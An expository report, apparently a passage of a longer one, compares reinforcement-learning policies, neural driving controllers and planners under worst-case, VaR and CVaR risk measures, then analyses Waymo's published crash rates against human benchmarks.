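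Policies trained without disturbances were fragile. PPO's control of a simulated running robot worsened quickly as noise increased, especially when the noise appeared only after training. In another test, a language model attacked a PPO policy for a four-legged robot by feeding it false readings it chose. These attacks lowered performance more than random noise from the same range, and attacks every 100 steps lowered it more than attacks every 500.

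Methods designed for robustness also performed poorly. OMPO, for example, lost much of its performance when gravity, wind or the robot's shape changed. Among three others that Gu and colleagues tested on robot-arm tasks, RSC held up better than ATLA and DBC but may need more efficient training. The researchers present these comparisons as learning curves, which show large losses of performance but not exactly how many methods would change rank between nominal and disturbed conditions.

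### Is worst-case training too cautious?

Critics object that worst-case methods sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to protect against something that will almost never happen. Rigter considers this a shortcoming of robust optimisation. Suppose Policy Y's expected returns were 60 on a dry floor and 45 on a wet one, while X's were still 100 and 40. The robust criterion would rank Y above X, even though Y's expected return is 40 points lower on the dry floor and only 5 points higher on the wet one.

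One remedy is minimax regret, which selects the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best policy for each environment. If X and Y are the only options, X falls short by at most 5 points and Y by as much as 40, so it selects X. With the earlier figures, it would still select Y, whose largest shortfall is 20 points, compared with 30 for X.

The four problems that Rigter and colleagues studied show how much the price of caution varies. The table compares the policy for the mean with the policies that optimise the tail first and then the mean:

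| Problem | Mean given up, worst-20% policy | Gain in the worst 20% | Mean given up, worst-2% policy | Gain in the worst 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | 14.5 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 29.5 |
| Betting game | 17.4 | 5.5 | 36.7 | 5.0 |
| Underwater treasure hunt | 25.0 | 30.3 | 36.9 | 72.0 |
| Los Angeles route (minutes) | 12.6 | 46.3 | 44.0 | 104.8 |

*Low numbers are good in the columns for the mean given up, and high numbers are good in the columns for gains.*

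The objection is strongest in the betting game. The player starts with 5 units of money and usually ends with far more, because the odds are favourable. A policy optimised for the worst 2% of outcomes never bets, so it gives up an average of 37 units to protect 5. On the Los Angeles route, a driver who optimises the worst 20% adds about 13 minutes to the average trip and saves 46 minutes on the worst fifth of trips. Many people with a flight to catch would accept that. Optimising the worst 2% instead raises the average trip from 120 minutes to 164, which is much harder to justify for everyday travel. The driving figures depend on rare, severe traffic jams that the researchers added to the historical data.

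In some cases, caution does not lower average return, as in LightDark and in LaserTag with PFT-DPW. Gu and colleagues report another case, in which PCRPO, a method that trains policies under safety limits, did better on a simulated walking task with random disturbances than without them. The disturbances were present in both training and testing, and the researchers suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance during training may improve overall performance. Another safety method, CRPO, quickly got worse under the same disturbances.

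Pessimism can also protect average return when the simulator has errors. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns only from a fixed set of past data. A common approach is to build a model of the environment from the data and train a policy inside it. The policy may then learn to exploit parts of the model that the data barely cover, where high predicted returns are often mistakes. To prevent this, Rigter trains the model adversarially, so that it predicts poor results for unfamiliar actions. The resulting policy has a lower predicted return, but much of the difference might never have been achievable in the real environment.

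## Driving controllers compared in simulation

A simulator can repeat the same manoeuvre thousands of times, so engineers can study a controller's worst runs without waiting for them to happen on a road. Two studies from 2022 ranked neural-network controllers in simulation under several measures of risk. More recent work compares complete driving systems in ordinary traffic and in traffic designed to cause crashes.

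### The robustness margin

Instead of recording only whether a run broke a rule, Lindemann and colleagues score it by its robustness margin, which is how far the run stays from breaking the rule. Suppose a car must always stay within 2.25 metres of its intended path. If $e(t)$ is its distance from the path at time $t$, the margin of the run is

$$\rho = \min_t\,\big(2.25 - |e(t)|\big)$$

A car that strays at most 1.75 metres has a margin of 0.5, and one that strays 2.75 metres has a margin of −0.5. A car with a margin of 0.5 would still follow the rule under any disturbance that moves it by less than half a metre at every moment.

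Engineers write more complicated rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about timing. "Always" takes the smallest margin over a period, and "eventually" takes the largest. For example, a rule might require the car to come within 1.25 metres of its path at some point in the first five seconds and stay there for five seconds. Each possible starting moment begins a five-second window, and the car's largest error in that window determines the window's margin. The run's margin is the largest of these margins. If the largest error in the best window is 0.9 metres, the run's margin is 1.25 − 0.9 = 0.35 metres.

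Lindemann and colleagues reverse the sign of the margin, so lower numbers are safer and a negative number means the run kept the rule. In one of their examples, the voltage in an electrical circuit must fall below 1 volt within two seconds and stay there. The VaR for the worst 10% of cases is about −0.38, so in at least 90% of cases the voltage could be almost 0.38 volts higher throughout without breaking the rule.

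### Four lane-keeping controllers

Lindemann and colleagues trained four neural networks to steer a car through a double left turn at 20 km/h in the CARLA simulator. Two learned to imitate the steering of CARLA's built-in controller. The other two used control barrier functions, which define a set of safe states, to keep the car within that set. One controller of each kind received the full state of the car. The others had less information, and one of them estimated the car's distance from the path using dashboard camera images.

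Each controller drove 1,000 times. The car started up to 1 metre from the path and up to 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) off course, and random noise disturbed the steering. The two controllers with partial information did badly, keeping within 2.25 metres of the path in only 0.5% and 36.4% of runs. The two with full information were much closer:

| Criterion (lower is safer) | Imitation learning | Barrier function | Intervals overlap? |
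|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.610 to −0.248 | −0.736 to −0.375 | yes |
| VaR at 15% | −0.258 to −0.168 | −0.125 to 0.135 | no |
| VaR at 5% | −0.168 to 0.462 | 0.105 to 1.125 | yes |
| CVaR, worst 15% | −2.354 to 1.436 | −1.972 to 1.818 | yes |

*Negative margins in metres, with limits at 99% confidence.*

Lindemann and colleagues compare the upper limits, since a cautious engineer wants to know how bad the risk could be. On these limits, the barrier controller has the better mean (−0.375 against −0.248), but imitation learning is better on all three tail measures. They attribute the reversal to the barrier controller's long tail of bad runs and prefer imitation learning for this rule.

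The intervals are separate only for VaR at 15%. The CVaR intervals are almost useless, and the one for imitation learning covers the entire range, −2.25 to 1.25, to which the researchers limited the scores. But these distribution-free intervals are much wider than they need to be. Working back from the published limits gives estimated means of −0.43 for imitation learning and −0.56 for the barrier controller, and estimated CVaRs of −0.09 and 0.29. Even if the results vary as widely as the pass rates and score range allow, the gap in means is about 2.5 standard errors and the gap in CVaR is about 5, so the reversal is probably real.

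The reversal may not be due to risk aversion, though. Imitation learning kept the rule in 97.5% of runs and the barrier controller in 86.3%, so an evaluator who compared pass rates would choose imitation learning without giving extra weight to bad outcomes. The barrier controller has the better mean margin because it stays further inside the limit on its good runs. Someone who cares only whether the car leaves the lane has no reason to reward that extra distance.

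### The same controllers under other rules

Lindemann and colleagues tested four more rules. The first applies the 2.25-metre limit only after the first ten seconds. The second is the early recovery rule described above, and the third requires a similar recovery whenever the car strays more than 1.25 metres after the first ten seconds. The fourth requires a car that strays more than 1.25 metres to turn back towards the path within two seconds and keep that heading for at least one second.

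| Rule | Mean | VaR at 15% | VaR at 5% | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, whole run | −0.248 / **−0.375** | **−0.168** / 0.135 | **0.462** / 1.125 | **97.5%** / 86.3% |
| Distance, after 10 seconds | −0.254 / **−0.810** | −0.168 / **−0.944** | 0.462 / **−0.794** | 97.5% / **100%** |
| Early recovery | **−0.652** / −0.297 | **−0.584** / −0.157 | **−0.324** / 0.063 | **100%** / 99.8% |
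| Later recovery | **0.127** / 0.129 | 0.088 / **−0.015** | 0.248 / **0.055** | 70.3% / **97.4%** |
| Heading | −0.517 / **−0.553** | **−0.580** / −0.470 | −0.130 / **−0.320** | 100% / 100% |

*Each cell gives imitation learning first and the barrier function second, with the better figure in bold. Low numbers are good except for the pass rate. The margin figures are upper limits at 99% confidence.*

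After the first ten seconds, the barrier controller performs best on every measure. It broke the distance limit in 137 of its 1,000 runs, always within the first ten seconds. Imitation learning broke it in only 25 runs, but in each the car was outside the limit at some point after the first ten seconds. The barrier controller is worse than imitation learning at recovering from a bad starting position but better at following the path afterwards. If the researchers had started every car on its path, the barrier controller might have performed best from the beginning. The rule and starting position therefore matter at least as much here as the choice between the mean and the tail.

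Under the later recovery rule, the barrier and imitation learning controllers tie on the mean, but the barrier controller clearly leads in the tail, a pattern similar to that of the closest pairs of language models. For heading, the order changes twice. The barrier controller has a slightly better mean, imitation learning has the better VaR at 15% and 10%, and the barrier controller leads again at 5%. The evidence for the second change is weak because, with 1,000 runs, the confidence margin is slightly more than five percentage points, so the upper limit on VaR at 5% depends on the most extreme runs. Both controllers kept the heading rule in every run, so pass rates alone would show no difference.

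Comparing each pair of the four controllers on each of the five rules gives 30 comparisons. Three of these reverse when the ranking uses the upper limit on VaR at 15% instead of the mean, and all three are between the two controllers with full information.

### Six controllers for a small racing car

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, studied what happens to a ranking when the system changes. They used reinforcement learning to train six controllers to drive a one-tenth-scale racing car around a corner in a hallway. The car measures its distance from the walls with 21 laser beams, and the margin is how far this distance exceeds a set minimum.

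The researchers trained the controllers with an idealised sensor that had only a little noise. In real hallways, beams can bounce off shiny surfaces and return distances that are much too long. The researchers therefore tested each controller with two other simulated sensors. One drops five randomly chosen beams for a whole run, and the other is a neural network trained to imitate readings from a real car. For all six controllers, the neural network produced steering commands closer to those from real readings than the idealised or beam-dropping sensor did, although the match was still poor for controller 5.

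Each controller drove 50,000 times with each sensor:

| Controller | VaR, ideal | VaR, dropped beams | VaR, learned | CVaR, ideal | CVaR, dropped beams | CVaR, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.07 | 11.13 | 12.22 | −8.02 | 15.18 | 16.66 |
| 2 | −5.89 | 8.40 | 8.53 | −4.36 | 12.59 | 12.13 |
| 3 | −3.66 | 16.49 | 11.88 | −3.03 | 20.08 | 18.40 |
| 4 | −9.05 | 2.63 | 10.60 | −7.91 | 10.64 | 15.21 |
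| 5 | −6.68 | 4.13 | 8.01 | −5.62 | 9.45 | 10.59 |
| 6 | −4.98 | 3.00 | 5.45 | −4.35 | 7.82 | 10.32 |

*Negative margins in hundredths of a metre, for the worst 10% of runs. Lower is safer. The figures are upper limits at 95% confidence.*

With dropped beams, controller 4 ranks first by VaR but third by CVaR, because the results in its worst 10% of runs range from fairly mild to much worse. Cleaveland and colleagues also varied the tail fraction and found that controller 4 had a very good CVaR over wide tails but fell behind others as the tail narrowed. They do not report means, so the table does not show whether the mean and CVaR rank the controllers differently.

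Controller 4 then drops to fourth place on both measures with the learned sensor. Cleaveland and colleagues argue that its poor results in the extreme tail correctly predicted that it would do badly with more realistic readings. The CVaR rankings with dropped beams and with the learned sensor agree on 14 of the 15 pairs of controllers, while the two VaR rankings agree on only 11. This is modest evidence that CVaR predicts performance in a new setting better than VaR does, since the comparison covers only six controllers and one corner.

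Changing the sensor affected the rankings far more than changing the risk measure. Switching from VaR to CVaR reversed no pairs of controllers with the ideal sensor, two with dropped beams and one with the learned sensor. Switching from the ideal to the learned sensor reversed ten pairs under VaR and nine under CVaR. Controller 1 was the safest with the ideal sensor and one of the two worst with the learned one. None of the six controllers looks fit to use, because every VaR and CVaR was above zero when the sensor was imperfect.

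### When a ranking survives a change of system

Cleaveland and colleagues also proved when a change of system cannot reverse a ranking. Run the original and changed systems with the same random draws, and suppose their states never differ by more than $\Delta$ at any moment. The robustness margin of each run then changes by at most $\Delta$. Write $\rho$ for the margin in the original system, $\bar\rho$ for the margin in the changed one, and $R$ for the measure of risk. If $R$ has the monotonicity and translation invariance properties of coherent risk measures, then

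$$R(-\bar\rho) \le R(-\rho) + \Delta$$

The mean, VaR and CVaR all qualify. The inequality also holds in the other direction, so the safer controller's risk can rise by at most $\Delta$ and the riskier controller's risk can fall by at most $\Delta$. If their risks originally differed by at least $2\Delta$, the safer controller still ranks at least as high.

The guarantee is far too strict for the racing car. The largest difference in state between the dropped-beam and learned sensors ranged from 257 to 293 on the table's scale, depending on the controller. The guarantee therefore requires a CVaR gap of more than 500 between controllers, but the largest is only 12.3. Switching sensors changed the CVaR figures by less than 5. The bound can be so loose partly because two cars may be metres apart along the hallway but equally far from the walls.

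A second theorem treats the difference between the two systems as random and adds its risk, instead of its maximum, to the original risk. The theorem requires a subadditive risk measure such as CVaR. Cleaveland and colleagues also apply it to VaR, which is not subadditive, so the theorem does not guarantee the VaR bounds. Ranking the controllers by their CVaR bounds correctly places 6 and 5 as the safest two but puts five of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. The plain CVaR ranking with dropped beams put only one pair in the wrong order.

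Rankings were more stable in a second case, an underwater vehicle that has to follow a pipeline at a suitable distance for its sonar. The researchers trained four controllers with different settings for the safe range. They ran each 5,000 times in a simplified model and 300 times in a detailed physics simulator:

| Safe-range setting | VaR, simplified | VaR, detailed | CVaR, simplified | CVaR, detailed |
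|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.12 | −7.94 | −7.03 | −4.37 |
| 15 | −1.89 | 5.08 | 2.31 | 13.12 |
| 30 | −8.29 | −6.03 | −5.27 | 8.78 |
| 50 | −10.07 | −8.40 | −7.37 | −5.49 |

*Worst 10% of runs. Lower is safer. The figures are upper limits at 95% confidence.*

The CVaR order is the same in both simulators, and the VaR order changes only for the two best controllers, which were nearly tied. Cleaveland and colleagues see this as support for their theory, but their theorem did not guarantee it, because the states differed by at least 20 and the largest gap in CVaR was under 10.

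A ranking can also stay the same while a more important result changes. The controller with a setting of 30 stays third on CVaR, but its CVaR rises from −5.27 (safe) to 8.78 (unsafe). The size of the increase is uncertain because, with only 300 runs, the confidence limit places about 70% of the tail's weight on an assumed worst value.

### Choosing a trajectory

The comparisons so far rank whole controllers by their results over many runs. During each trip, a self-driving car's planner (the program that decides where the car should go) also repeatedly chooses among several possible trajectories for the next few seconds. CVaR can be used to compare either controllers or trajectories, but a controller's tail consists of complete test runs, while a trajectory's tail consists of futures predicted from a single moment.

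Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives an example of the smaller choice. A car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. It can keep its speed, slow gently, brake to a stop or move 1 metre sideways. There is a 0.1% chance that a pedestrian steps into the road whatever the car does. There is also a 0.9% chance that a pedestrian crosses if the car slows at all, taking this as an invitation. The cost of a collision is the square of the car's speed at impact:

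| Trajectory | Chance of collision | Expected cost | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 0.1% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 22.5 | 225 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move sideways | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Lower is better.*

Keeping speed is better than slowing gently on expected cost but worse in the worst case. The ranking reverses at a tail fraction of 0.225/175, or about 0.13% of cases. This reversal depends on assuming that slowing encourages people to cross. Without that assumption, both trajectories would have the same 0.1% chance of a collision, and slowing gently would be better at every tail fraction because the impact would be slower.

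Braking and moving sideways avoid every collision but break other rules. Wongpiromsarn arranges the rules in a rulebook, a list with an order of priority. Avoiding collisions comes first and staying in lane second. Keeping traffic moving and passenger comfort come last, with no order between them. Each rule has its own risk measure and a threshold, and the planner counts only the amount by which the risk exceeds the threshold:

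$$\max(\text{risk} - \text{threshold},\, 0)$$

A lower-priority rule can therefore decide between trajectories that are all acceptable under a higher one. The preferred trajectory changes with these settings:

| Collision measure | Collision threshold | Lane threshold | Preferred trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 0.1% or more | 0 | any | Keep speed |
| VaR below 0.1% | 0 | under 1 metre | Brake to a stop |
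| VaR below 0.1% | 0 | 1 metre or more | Move sideways |
| Worst case | 175 to just under 225 | under 1 metre | Slow gently |

The threshold can matter as much as the risk measure. Even a risk-neutral planner, which uses expected cost, would brake or move sideways at a threshold of zero, because keeping speed has a small positive expected cost. At a threshold of 0.225, it would keep its speed. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every setting. The example shows how the choice works, but its probabilities are illustrative and can't be used to estimate how often a real car would face it.

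### Full planners in ordinary and adversarial traffic

Adversarial tests expose a car to road users who behave dangerously, such as a pedestrian running into the road. The most useful are closed-loop, meaning the planner's actions affect what happens next in the simulation.

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025) compares versions of one planner that differ in how they judge candidate trajectories. One version assumes that everyone keeps moving at a constant velocity. The others use a neural network to predict several possible futures for each candidate. They minimise the expected cost, the CVaR over the worst half of predictions, or the worst predicted cost, or they limit the predicted chance of a collision. Zhao and Soatto's own version minimises the expected cost over a mixture of 20% normal predictions and 80% adversarial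 ones, which the network steers towards a collision.

In ordinary traffic, all the versions they compared with their own scored between 91% and 92%, so that test could barely separate them. The adversarial tests separated them clearly:

| How the planner judges trajectories | Fast pedestrian | Slow pedestrian | Average of the two | Pedestrian and other cars | Car running a red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
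| Constant velocity | 53.3 | 82.8 | 68.1 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| Expected cost | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| CVaR, worst half | 68.3 | 100.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 87.2 |
| Worst case | 91.9 | 49.0 | 70.5 | 81.3 | 86.5 |
| No predicted collisions | 74.4 | 92.8 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 |
| Predicted collisions at most 10% | 71.3 | 100.0 | 85.6 | 80.7 | 79.2 |
| Normal and adversarial mixture | 74.2 | 100.0 | 87.1 | 85.5 | 87.2 |

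*Closed-loop score out of 100. Higher is better.*

The worst-case version, which always prepares for the worst prediction, did best when a pedestrian ran into the road and worst when a pedestrian walked slowly. In the second situation, the car should speed up slightly and pass before the pedestrian reaches its lane. If it slows down, the pedestrian steps in front of it when there may be too little time to stop. The worst-case version therefore has the lowest minimum score across the two situations, 49.0, which shows that a planner that is cautious about trajectories can do badly under a worst-case criterion.

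The moderately cautious CVaR version averaged 83.5 over the three groups of tests, compared with 79.5 for the expected-cost version, although expected cost was slightly ahead when other cars were present. The mixture had the highest overall score, 86.6. Planning only for adversarial predictions scored 62.1 in the single-pedestrian tests, lower than ignoring those predictions altogether. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

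Ranking the seven versions by the worse of their two single-pedestrian scores, instead of the average, reverses the order of four of the 21 pairs. The version that allows no predicted collisions rises from fourth to first, but it leads the mixture by only 0.2 points on this measure and trails it by 3.5 points on the average.

Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, provide a comparison of systems with different designs. RiSE-Drive takes the candidate trajectories of an existing planner, DrivoR, and predicts how each would turn out under four possible futures. It ranks the candidates by the average of their mean and their CVaR over the worst 20%, with a small penalty for disagreement between the four futures. The researchers tested it on HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator with four levels of difficulty:

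| Planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Overall | Worst level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiSE-Drive | 74.6 | 37.2 | 22.7 | 39.2 | 39.5 | 22.7 |
| DrivoR | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 | 18.8 |
| UniAD | 64.9 | 45.8 | 20.6 | 6.6 | 32.7 | 6.6 |
| LTF | 58.9 | 18.0 | 9.8 | 25.9 | 23.7 | 9.8 |
| VAD | 36.3 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 13.4 | 8.0 |

*Higher is better.*

DrivoR scores higher than UniAD on easy and extreme scenarios, but UniAD scores higher on medium and hard ones. UniAD ranks third overall but last when controllers are ranked by their scores at their worst difficulty level. It leads VAD by 19.3 points overall and trails it by only 1.4 at the worst level, so without confidence intervals the evidence for that reversal is weak. UniAD also scores 19 points below LTF on extreme scenarios, which is more convincing evidence that it has a particular weakness there.

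RiSE-Drive keeps its lead over DrivoR at every level, and the lead grows from 1.3 points on easy scenarios to 6.7 on extreme ones. It also leads on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, by 94.2 to 93.1 on the ordinary test and 51.3 to 48.3 on a harder one, though it makes slightly slower progress along the route. CVaR explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers built the system up from a simplified version, the risk-sensitive ranking contributed 0.3 of the 2.3 points gained on the ordinary test and 0.7 of the 5.7 gained on the harder one.

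DrivoR's high score in ordinary driving did not carry over to another set of unusual hazards. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) tested seven planners on edited versions of driving scenes while keeping the navigation command and driving history unchanged. DrivoR had the lowest rate of complying with the hazard, 4.86%, and the older ST-P3 had the highest, 21.03%. AutoVLA also beat DrivoR, although it scores four points lower on the ordinary NAVSIM test. The two benchmarks use different scenes and scoring rules, so this is not a reversal on the same data, but it is a good reason not to treat a high average score as evidence of safety in rare situations.

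A planner can lose more of its score under attack and still rank higher. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) compared two planners in 25 closed-loop scenarios in which another car cut in and braked. The planner that was better under normal conditions lost more of its score. But a planner that fell from 90 to 70, for example, would still be ahead of one that fell from 75 to 65, so an evaluator needs the final scores as well as the size of the drop.

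The method of testing can also change which system looks safest. In an open-loop test, the car's planned path does not affect the recorded traffic. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared different sets of dangerous scenes for retraining two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. One set gave DiffusionDrive its best collision rate in an open-loop adversarial test, but its closed-loop collision rate rose from 37.5% before retraining to 38.8%. Retraining on the paper's own scenes gave a worse open-loop result but cut the closed-loop collision rate to 19.2%. SparseDrive had fewer closed-loop collisions than DiffusionDrive before retraining and after retraining on either set, so the ranking of the planners stayed the same even though the ranking of the training methods changed.

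The people who design a test choose how strong its attacks are. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports a comparison that used the same 100 scenarios on each platform with and without an attacking vehicle. The researchers included only attacks that a car could avoid by braking. The two learned planners still failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often when the attacker was present, and almost all the extra failures were collisions in which the planner was at fault. On one platform, a rival method that moved the attacker further from its original path caused more failures, and the researchers could match it by raising a severity setting in their own method. These failure rates are useful for comparing planners under the same attack, but estimating the risk of an ordinary trip from them would require knowing how often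 such attacks happen on real roads.

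## Crash records of driverless cars on public roads

On public roads, dangerous situations occur as often as they do in ordinary driving. The largest public record comes from Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo's own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the company's safety claims with California's decision in November to bar its cars from freeways.

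The ranking of Waymo's software against human drivers would reverse at high enough risk aversion if Waymo had fewer crashes overall but more of the worst ones. If Waymo has a lower rate of crashes at or above every level of severity, it first-order dominates human drivers per mile.

### Crash rates by severity

Waymo publishes its crash rates beside a human benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The benchmark uses police crash records and official mileage for streets other than freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, it is adjusted for the estimated 32% not reported to the police. Waymo's own crash counts come from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The methods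 follow peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers, which covered 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles.

| Severity | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

*Lower ratios favour Waymo. The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals treat the human rate as exactly known.*

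The ranking does not reverse at any of these levels. Waymo's advantage is larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general. The benchmark would have to overstate the human rate of serious crashes more than sixfold before the interval included equal rates. Waymo also has lower rates in each of the five cities. Its smallest reduction in injury crashes is 65%, in Los Angeles.

The mix of crashes helps to explain the pattern. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 97% fewer involving no other vehicle or person, but only 48% fewer rear-end ones, which make up almost half of its injury crashes.

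An independent study points the same way. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo with human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, supported the work. The researchers read the description of each incident and kept only those that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes:

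| Severity | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| No injury | 43 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.49 |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Death | 0 | 0 | none given |

*Lower ratios favour Waymo. Seven crashes of unknown but nonfatal severity appear only in the first row.*

Waymo's cars rarely caused the rear-end crashes. In 13 of the 15 that involved only two vehicles, the other vehicle hit the Waymo.

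Humans did better in two small categories. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Its crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. In Waymo's larger and later data, its injury crash rate was 86% lower than the human rate for crashes with cyclists and 84% lower in Austin, so chance probably explains both earlier results.

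### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had

$$271.3 \times 0.022 \approx 6$$

fatal crashes over Waymo's miles. This count includes each vehicle in a crash, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national rate of 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which implies three or four deaths over the same distance. The national rate covers all roads, so the local one is a closer match.

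The absence of fatal crashes from the 2021–2024 data is weak evidence that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. The probability that a fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes has none in $m$ million miles is $e^{-0.022m}$, so over 50 million miles it would have a 33% chance of the same record.

In the data through June 2026, the category for serious injury or death contains only three crashes, so at most three were fatal. Even if all three were, that would be half the number expected from human drivers. But a fleet with a human-level rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, and the true rate could still be up to about 1.5 times the human one. Waymo's count also omits crashes for which it has not yet obtained a police report. The data are therefore some evidence against a reversal in deaths, but they can't rule one out.

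How many more miles Waymo needs depends on how much safer it really is:

| True reduction in fatal crashes | Miles for an 80% chance of showing it |
|---|---|
| 95% | 170 million |
| 80% | 330 million |
| 50% | 1.1 billion |
| 20% | about 8 billion |

*For a two-sided test at the 5% level, with a human rate of 0.022 per million miles.*

If Waymo prevents deaths as effectively as it seems to prevent serious injuries, the existing miles are probably enough to show it. If it only halves deaths, showing that would take about four times as many miles. Using the national rate as the baseline would raise every figure in the table by 60% to 100%.

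Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, made this objection when Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman called it disingenuous for the company to say it was already saving lives. Koopman estimated that at that pace Waymo might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. The fleet's growth has greatly reduced the time needed, but the point about deaths still applies.

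### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo calls its data "unequivocal" and says at least 841 people avoided injuries. That number is the expected count of injury crashes minus the actual count, so it depends on the benchmark used to estimate the expected count.

The choice of benchmark can greatly change the size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's adjusted benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27. Their rate covers a much wider area, including Oakland, and counts only crashes reported to the police. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90% below its adjusted benchmark but only 47% below Teoh and colleagues' rate. The same substitution would shrink the reduction across all the cities from 82% to about 55%.

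Those lower percentages are unfair to Waymo, because they compare all its reported injuries with only the human ones reported to police. Teoh and colleagues avoided this by also leaving out Waymo's most minor crashes, and found an 81% reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's adjustment for location is reasonable, since dense parts of a city tend to have more crashes. Waymo does better than human drivers in every version of the comparison, but the exact percentage is less certain than its narrow interval suggests, because the interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the benchmark.

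Another criticism is that average human driving sets a low standard, because the average includes a tail of drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues treat comparisons with average drivers and with good drivers as answering different questions. A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis may care about the average driver, but a careful person deciding whether to drive home or take a Waymo should use a stricter standard.

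If careful drivers crashed at a quarter of the average rate, they would have about 256 injury crashes over the miles Waymo has driven, compared with Waymo's 183, and about 15 serious ones, compared with Waymo's 3. Waymo would still have fewer of both, but its reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 82% to 29%. The true rate for careful drivers is hard to establish because official mileage figures do not separate them from other drivers. Waymo's page also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for newer human-driven vehicles. This helps to answer the objection that Waymo benefits from modern cars, but the comparison can still include drunk drivers.

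Part of the reduction in injuries comes from Waymos driving with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the independent study, 31 of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo. Of those, 19% caused or might have caused an injury, compared with 45% of the crashes with people in the Waymo. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

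The results apply only to the conditions in which the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are concerned that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. The cities in the data also get little snow. The figures combine several years of software versions, so a recent version could be better or worse than the average.

### One fault in thousands of cars

A crash rate per mile doesn't show whether failures happen separately or together. Waymo's fleet has about 4,500 cars. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, the fleet averages 0.45 a day, and a day with ten or more is practically impossible. If instead they all come from a single fault that disables every car on one day in 10,000, the average is the same, but all 4,500 failures happen on that one day. Over the worst 1% of days, the fleet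 averages about 3 failures a day if they are independent and 45 if they share a cause.

The two fleets would look the same in the usual severity table, because it records outcomes per mile rather than per day. Human drivers are closer to the first fleet, although fog or ice can make many of them crash at once. Waymo's cars share software, so when one mishandles a situation, others may do the same. But most faults cause failures only in particular conditions, such as a certain kind of roadworks, so the failures are spread out over time.

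In June 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a Waymo recall after several cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. According to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026), three cars later entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that the incursions had persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after incidents in May.

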